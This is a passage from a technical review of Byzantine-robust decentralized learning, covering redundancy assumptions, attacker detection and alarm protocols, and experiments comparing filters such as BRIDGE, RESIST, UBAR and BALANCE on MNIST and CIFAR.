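There are three main ways to remove the floor, and each adds an assumption that rules out the two-case argument. Gupta and Vaidya assume redundancy, which means that any M − 2b honest nodes have the same joint minimiser as any larger group of honest nodes that contains them. They proved that an algorithm needs this condition to find the honest optimum exactly.

If nodes can exchange their whole cost functions, they can find the correct minimiser with a simple search for a group of M − b nodes in which every subgroup of M − 2b has the same minimiser as the whole group. Such a group exists, since any M − b honest nodes form one. Any group the search finds has at least M − 2b honest members. Their minimiser is the correct one, so the whole group's minimiser is correct too.

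Honest nodes' cost functions can differ and still be redundant. Suppose five honest nodes and one Byzantine node estimate a vector w with two entries, and each honest node measures w without noise along one direction. No node can find w alone, but any two that measure along different directions can find it together. If the five directions are evenly spread, any four honest nodes determine w, so the cost functions are redundant. Suppose instead that four honest nodes measure only the first entry and one measures only the second. If the Byzantine node reports a different value for the second entry, the other four nodes can't tell which report is right.

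Ruan and colleagues' floor leads to the same conclusion. All honest gradients vanish at the true w, so G = 0 in both examples. Take the smallest possible κ, which is ¼ here. For the evenly spread directions, B² = 1 and the floor is zero. For the lopsided ones, B² = 4, so κB² = 1 and the guarantee no longer holds.

Redundancy does not hold when honest nodes' data really conflict, as when they measure two rooms at different temperatures. Nodes cannot check whether it holds without knowing which of them are honest. It also fails for noisy samples, because sampling error gives different groups of nodes different minimisers. If the statistical risks are redundant, these differences shrink as N grows. Ruan and colleagues mention models so large that they fit every training sample, which gives all honest nodes a shared minimiser of the empirical risk. But a model that fits the training data perfectly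 need not minimise the statistical risk, and a smaller group of nodes may fit its own samples with many models that do not fit all the honest nodes' samples.

### Identifying the attackers

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, try to find the Byzantine nodes and cut their links. Their algorithm has three phases:

1. The nodes run an existing robust algorithm until their models nearly agree.
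2. Each node splits a set of reserved samples into two halves and sends its neighbours a gradient estimate from each half. The neighbours compute a score from the two estimates and cut the incoming link if the score is above a threshold. The threshold limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accused nodes that are in fact honest.
3. The nodes train on the remaining network without a filter.

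Cutting links leaves unequal mixing weights, so the third phase also has to deal with β. The nodes exchange auxiliary vectors. Each node j computes its long-run weight p_j from these vectors and divides its gradient by p_j. A node with weight ⅔ then takes smaller steps than one with weight ⅓, so the two count equally. In the example with rooms at 18 and 22 degrees, this would move the result from 19.33 to 20.

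Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm converges to a stationary point of the honest nodes' average empirical risk at a rate of order 1/√(rK) after K iterations, as fast as decentralized training without attackers. This does not contradict the impossibility result for arbitrary costs, because the paper assumes that all honest samples come from one distribution and that each Byzantine node's samples come from a different one.

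The main objection to using the method here is that it assumes honest nodes draw their data from a common distribution. If their data differ, an unusual gradient is no longer evidence of an attack, and the test may cut off the only node that has data on some rare case. If the distribution is common, BRIDGE's error already tends to zero as N grows, so identifying attackers improves accuracy at a given N but isn't needed for the error to vanish. Detection also happens only once, so a node that behaves well until the third phase and then starts to lie would not be filtered.

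### Raising an alarm

*VALID*, by Bakshi, Ghasvarianjahromi and colleagues, changes the criterion for success. All nodes must converge to the exact minimiser of the average risk when there are no attackers, but if there are attackers, each honest node must either end with an acceptable model or declare that an adversary is present.

The nodes run ordinary decentralized gradient descent with no filter, exchanging both models and gradients, and check the record afterwards. Each node draws a random key. The nodes publish short numerical summaries (hashes) of the messages they exchanged and only then reveal their keys, so that an attacker cannot adapt its summaries to the keys. Because the summaries and the update rule are both linear in the messages, neighbours can verify that a node followed the rule without seeing its whole record. The nodes also check that the final gradients sum to nearly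 zero, as they must at the minimum of the average, and that their mean square does not exceed a known bound V on heterogeneity. If any check fails, the node that detects the failure raises an alarm and the others pass it on.

An attacker can pass all these checks by behaving like an honest node with different data. Suppose nine honest thermometers have a true mean of 20 degrees, the tenth node is Byzantine, and V = 1. If the final model is 20 + e, each honest gradient is e, so the attacker must report a gradient of −9e to make the sum zero. The mean square is then (9e² + 81e²)/10 = 9e², which stays within the bound if e is at most ⅓. The attacker can therefore move the result to 20.33 degrees undetected by pretending to have a mean of 23.33 degrees.

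For b attackers and identical honest nodes, the same calculation gives a possible squared error of Vb/(M − b), which is again heterogeneity multiplied by roughly the attackers' share. Bakshi and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can do better. If such a protocol succeeds without attackers, then attackers can steer it, undetected, to any model consistent with the honest data and the bound V. In Sundaram and Gharesifard's result, an undetected adversary could choose any value, because they put no limit on how much honest costs may differ. VALID keeps exact optimality when there are no attacks and confines an undetected attacker to a neighbourhood whose size depends on V.

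VALID's guarantee here requires strongly convex losses and a correct value of V. If V is too small, honest nodes with unusual data set off the alarm. If it is too large, an attacker can deviate further without setting it off. The honest nodes only have to form a connected network, which is a much weaker condition than BRIDGE requires.

Fang and colleagues object that VALID relies on private keys or secret sharing among honest nodes, which makes it unsuitable where communication links are not secure. The keys are only random numbers that each node draws for itself and later publishes, but the checks do assume that messages between honest nodes arrive unaltered. A more basic weakness is that VALID's definition of success includes the outcome in which every honest node raises the alarm and none has a model. A single attacker can force this outcome every time by sending obvious nonsense. Bakshi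 and colleagues suggest that the nodes could then switch to a Byzantine-resilient algorithm, but this brings back the error floor when the nodes hold different data.

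## What experiments show about agreement and accuracy

Most experiments in this field mainly report the share of test images that the models classify correctly. Few also measure agreement. The distance to w* is harder to measure, because nobody knows w* for real data.

### The first BRIDGE tests

In 2019 Yang and Bajwa tested BRIDGE on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. They divided the training images equally among 100 nodes, so each node had N = 600 images, and linked each pair of nodes with probability ½. Ten randomly chosen nodes were Byzantine and broadcast random vectors at every iteration. The honest nodes trained a linear classifier with d = 7,840 parameters.

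In a second test, ten nodes with 500 images each trained a small convolutional neural network. The single Byzantine node broadcast random values from the same distribution that the honest nodes used to initialise their networks. The results are averages over 100 trials.

| Method | Linear classifier, 100 nodes | Neural network, 10 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no attack | 89.8% | 96.2% |
| No filter, attack | 10.3% | 10.3% |
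| ByRDiE, attack | 89.2% | not tested |
| BRIDGE, attack | 89.3% | 95.8% |
| Each node alone | 84.3% | 92.3% |

Without a filter, the attack reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. BRIDGE kept about nine tenths of the accuracy gained from cooperation in both tests (5.0 of 5.5 percentage points for the linear classifier and 3.5 of 3.9 for the neural network). The difference between BRIDGE and ByRDiE is too small to be meaningful, since an accuracy of 89% on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points.

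Yang and Bajwa report that honest nodes reached agreement under attack with BRIDGE and ByRDiE, but not with the unfiltered method. They report only whether the nodes agreed, without giving a measured distance between models or a threshold for agreement. The unfiltered runs failed on both agreement and accuracy, which has to do with the choice of attack. The Byzantine nodes sent new random messages at every iteration, and because honest nodes had different Byzantine neighbours, these messages kept pushing their models in different directions. If the Byzantine nodes had instead all kept sending the same useless model, Sundaram and Gharesifard's result suggests that the honest nodes would have agreed on it, with equally poor accuracy.

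### What accuracy can hide

A linear digit classifier computes a score for each digit and picks the highest. Doubling all its weights doubles every score but changes no prediction. The models w* and 2w* therefore have the same accuracy, although the distance between them equals the norm of w*. A model with high accuracy is useful but may still be far from w*.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of agreement. If all nodes have similar data, two groups of honest nodes that never agree can both classify well. The measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers average the accuracies of the nodes' models or test the average model. Suppose ten nodes each hold images of a different digit, start from zero weights and take one gradient step on the usual softmax loss. Each node's model then assigns its own digit to practically every image and scores about 10%. But the average of the ten models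 is the same model that one gradient step on all the data would produce. It compares each image with the average image of every digit and does much better than guessing.

### RESIST under limited attacks

Fang and colleagues tested RESIST on MNIST with a regularised linear classifier, usually on 50 nodes with 1,200 images each. The attacker replaced the messages on some links with random numbers between −1 and 0. Unfiltered descent reached 88.16% accuracy without an attack, but dropped sharply when the attacker controlled a single link. RESIST's accuracy fell only gradually as b rose to 16, by about 1.1 points between b = 2 and b = 8. At b = 4, the attack lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points relative to the same algorithm without an attack.

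These attacks were much weaker than the theorems allow. In the theory, b limits how many incoming links can be attacked at each node, so with b = 4 the attacker could alter 200 messages per round in a network of 50 nodes. In the experiments, b was the total for the whole network, so the attacker altered only four messages per round, on the same links throughout a run.

The largest setting, b = 16, also falls outside the theory. Fang and colleagues linked all 50 nodes to each other to satisfy RESIST's condition on the network, but meeting that condition for b = 16 takes at least 65 nodes. The good result there is therefore evidence of how RESIST performs under a mild attack, but it does not test the guarantee.

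Fang and colleagues also varied J, which sets how many filtering rounds precede each gradient step. On MNIST with b = 1, they compared J = 2, which matches BRIDGE, with 6, 11, 21 and 51. Larger values could reduce the training loss more over the same number of communication rounds, even though the nodes took fewer gradient steps. After about 4,000 rounds, the loss fell roughly geometrically, as the theory predicts for strongly convex losses. All the tested values of J are far below what the convergence theorem requires.

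The results were similar for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. Unfiltered training reached 59.24% accuracy without an attack and again failed when the attacker controlled one link. With RESIST, J = 3 and J = 6 gave higher accuracy than J = 2 at a similar speed. J = 9 was slower but also ended with higher accuracy than J = 2.

A larger J is supposed to bring the models closer together before each gradient step, but the results of these tests don't include the distance between models. On MNIST, Fang and colleagues evaluated the models after filtering and before the next gradient step, when they are probably closest together. The only hint of a mixing problem comes from varying the network size. With J = 11, training was stable for 10, 20 and 50 nodes, but with 100 nodes it began to oscillate after about 7,000 rounds. Raising J to 21 stopped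 the oscillation. Weak mixing is a plausible cause, and Fang and colleagues note that their theorem requires a larger J for larger networks, but average accuracy doesn't show whether the nodes drifted apart or oscillated together.

The same limitation affects their comparison of filters. They replaced the trimmed mean with the coordinate-wise median, Krum and Bulyan (a more elaborate variant of Krum) and found only minor differences in accuracy. Wu and colleagues had shown that the median and Krum can prevent agreement even without an attacker. Such a failure would hardly affect average accuracy when the data are identically distributed.

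### Unequal data as a test of mixing

Accuracy is better evidence that nodes have exchanged information when no node can do well alone. In their most extreme test, Fang and colleagues gave the images of each digit to a separate group of five nodes. A node that learned nothing from other groups would recognise only one digit and score about 10%. High average accuracy therefore means that information has spread through the network, although the nodes' models may still differ.

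In this test, RESIST's accuracy fell by only about 1% when the attacker controlled two links and about 3% when it controlled four. The earlier algorithm DRSA did about as well. The losses were smaller when each node held two digits instead of one.

The revised BRIDGE paper reported a much larger loss, about 8%, for an equally extreme division of the data. Fang and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of attack. An attacker on the links leaves the data intact, but a Byzantine node can corrupt its own data as well as its messages. When only a few nodes hold data for each digit, that can remove much of the network's information about a digit.

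### Good agreement with poor accuracy

Peng and colleagues plot accuracy and consensus error side by side. In their experiments, one of ten nodes is poisoned with flipped labels, so that a 2 is labeled 7 and a 7 is labeled 2. The nodes train a softmax classifier on MNIST or a deep neural network on CIFAR-100. The paper compares a plain weighted average with seven filters, including the trimmed mean, ClippedGossip and IOS, on three communication networks and three divisions of the data.

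Agreement and accuracy differ most clearly on the two-castle network, where the poisoned node supplies at most one ninth of the models that any honest node combines. For every method and every division of the data, the consensus error ended at around 10⁻⁵. If the plots define this error as the paper's theorems do, as the largest squared distance between an honest model and the honest average, every honest model ended within about 0.003 of that average. With identically distributed data, all methods were also about as accurate as training without an attack. When every node held different classes, most methods lost accuracy even though the nodes agreed as closely as before, and plain averaging remained among the most accurate methods.

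Part of this loss was unavoidable. When each node holds one MNIST digit, the poisoned node has all the training images of its digit, all mislabeled. The honest nodes' joint optimum depends only on the other nine digits, so it cannot score much above 90% on a test set with all ten. A method could reach that optimum exactly and still score below the attack-free baseline, which learns all ten digits. Comparing the methods with each other is more informative, because they all lack correct labels for the same digit.

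In a second network, the nodes form a line, and the poisoned node splits the honest ones into two groups that can communicate with each other only through it. With identically distributed data, all methods still came close to the baseline because each node could learn enough from its own images, so good accuracy here doesn't show that the groups had agreed. When every node held different classes, the accuracy of the trimmed mean, IOS and three other filters dropped severely, and the plain average did best.

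The third network, taken from the comparison of error bounds for poisoned labels, is a line of honest nodes that are all linked to the poisoned one. Filters such as IOS did better than the plain average when the data were identically distributed, but the plain average did better when each node had different classes, as those bounds predict.

### Stronger attacks

Zhang and colleagues test three attacks on a network of 150 nodes, 30 of them Byzantine, that trains a convolutional network on MNIST. In the first attack, Byzantine nodes train on images that are mostly noise. The other two attacks, unlike random messages, use the honest nodes' average gradient. The second adds a large random shift to half of that gradient, and the third reverses it. The table gives the accuracy of the honest nodes' average model.

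| Method | Noisy images | Shifted gradients | Reversed gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 65.0% | 37.3% | 10.4% |
| UBAR | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| IOS | 95.2% | 76.3% | 10.9% |
| BALANCE | 86.5% | 97.3% | 97.2% |

UBAR keeps neighbours whose models are close to the node's own and have a low loss, while BALANCE uses distance alone. No filter was best in every test. IOS came first against noisy images but did no better than an unfiltered average against reversed gradients. BALANCE was the weakest of the three filters against noisy images and the strongest against the other attacks. This ranking also depends on the data. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing instead of digits, BALANCE was the best filter against noisy images too. A good result against one attack is weak evidence of how a filter will do against another. Zhang and colleagues did not include the trimmed mean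 in their comparison.

They attribute the failures of IOS to its need to know the exact number of Byzantine neighbours. They argue that a wrong number can let the disagreement between honest nodes grow without limit. They do not report how much the honest nodes disagreed, so this explanation remains untested.

The proposed method, which identifies Byzantine nodes and cuts their links, reached about 97% accuracy against all three attacks. It identified nearly all the Byzantine neighbours, but in one MNIST test 39.9% of the nodes it flagged were honest, about twice the target of 20%.

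The same experiments show that a model can have good accuracy but poor optimality. Against reversed gradients, BALANCE reached 97.2% accuracy alone and 97.3% when Zhang and colleagues used it only as the first phase of their method. But the average gradient was at least ten times longer with the filters alone. Its length stayed between 1 and 10 or diverged, while with their method it fell to between 0.01 and 0.1.

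### Whether cooperation pays

BRIDGE clearly beat training alone on MNIST, where all nodes had similar data. With unequal data, a filter can resist an attack and still do worse than training alone. Vaishnav, Rangwala and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries*, compare several methods on two sets of activity data from wearable sensors. They divide each set unequally among 100 moving devices, of which 10% to 80% are Byzantine. The attackers send noisy models and lie about which devices are connected. None of Krum, BALANCE and UBAR consistently beat training alone.

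Vaishnav and colleagues propose a method in which each device selects partners whose models suit its own data and whose reports about the network are reliable. The honest devices' accuracy stayed above 86.2% on one data set and above 82.9% on the other, even when 80% of the devices were attackers. Each device trains a model for itself and there is no common w*, so these results are consistent with the limits on Byzantine agreement. With very many attackers, the honest devices do little better than they would alone.

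### The missing test of sample size

The optimality claim concerns what happens as N grows, but none of these experiments varies N alone. In the RESIST test of different network sizes, N falls from 6,000 to 600 as M rises from 10 to 100, which keeps the total at 60,000 images. Final accuracy hardly changes when the 100-node network uses the larger J, as one would expect if the nodes pool their data well. Because the total is fixed, the test cannot show how quickly the error shrinks with more data.

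Zhang and colleagues use synthetic data for a linear regression, so they know the true model. They use 200 samples per node for d = 80 and 100 for d = 30, so the number of samples and d change together. For attacks strong enough to detect, they report an optimality gap below 10⁻⁴.

That gap is too small to be the excess statistical risk. The noise in the data has variance 1, and with d = 80 the 120 honest nodes hold 24,000 samples. Even if the nodes pooled these samples perfectly, the expected excess risk would be about 80/(2 · 24,000), or 0.0017. The reported gap probably refers to the empirical risk, which the paper computes from the nodes' samples. If so, it measures algorithmic error but not statistical error.

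A direct test could use synthetic data, keeping the network, the attack and d fixed while increasing N from 100 to 10,000. At each N, researchers would run BRIDGE until the models stop changing noticeably, then record the largest difference between any two honest models and the largest distance of any honest model from w*. Under the theory, if the mixing weights stay about equally uneven, the distance from w* should fall to about a tenth of its value at N = 100. Comparing this distance with the error of a model trained on the pooled honest data would also give an estimate of the effective sample size.
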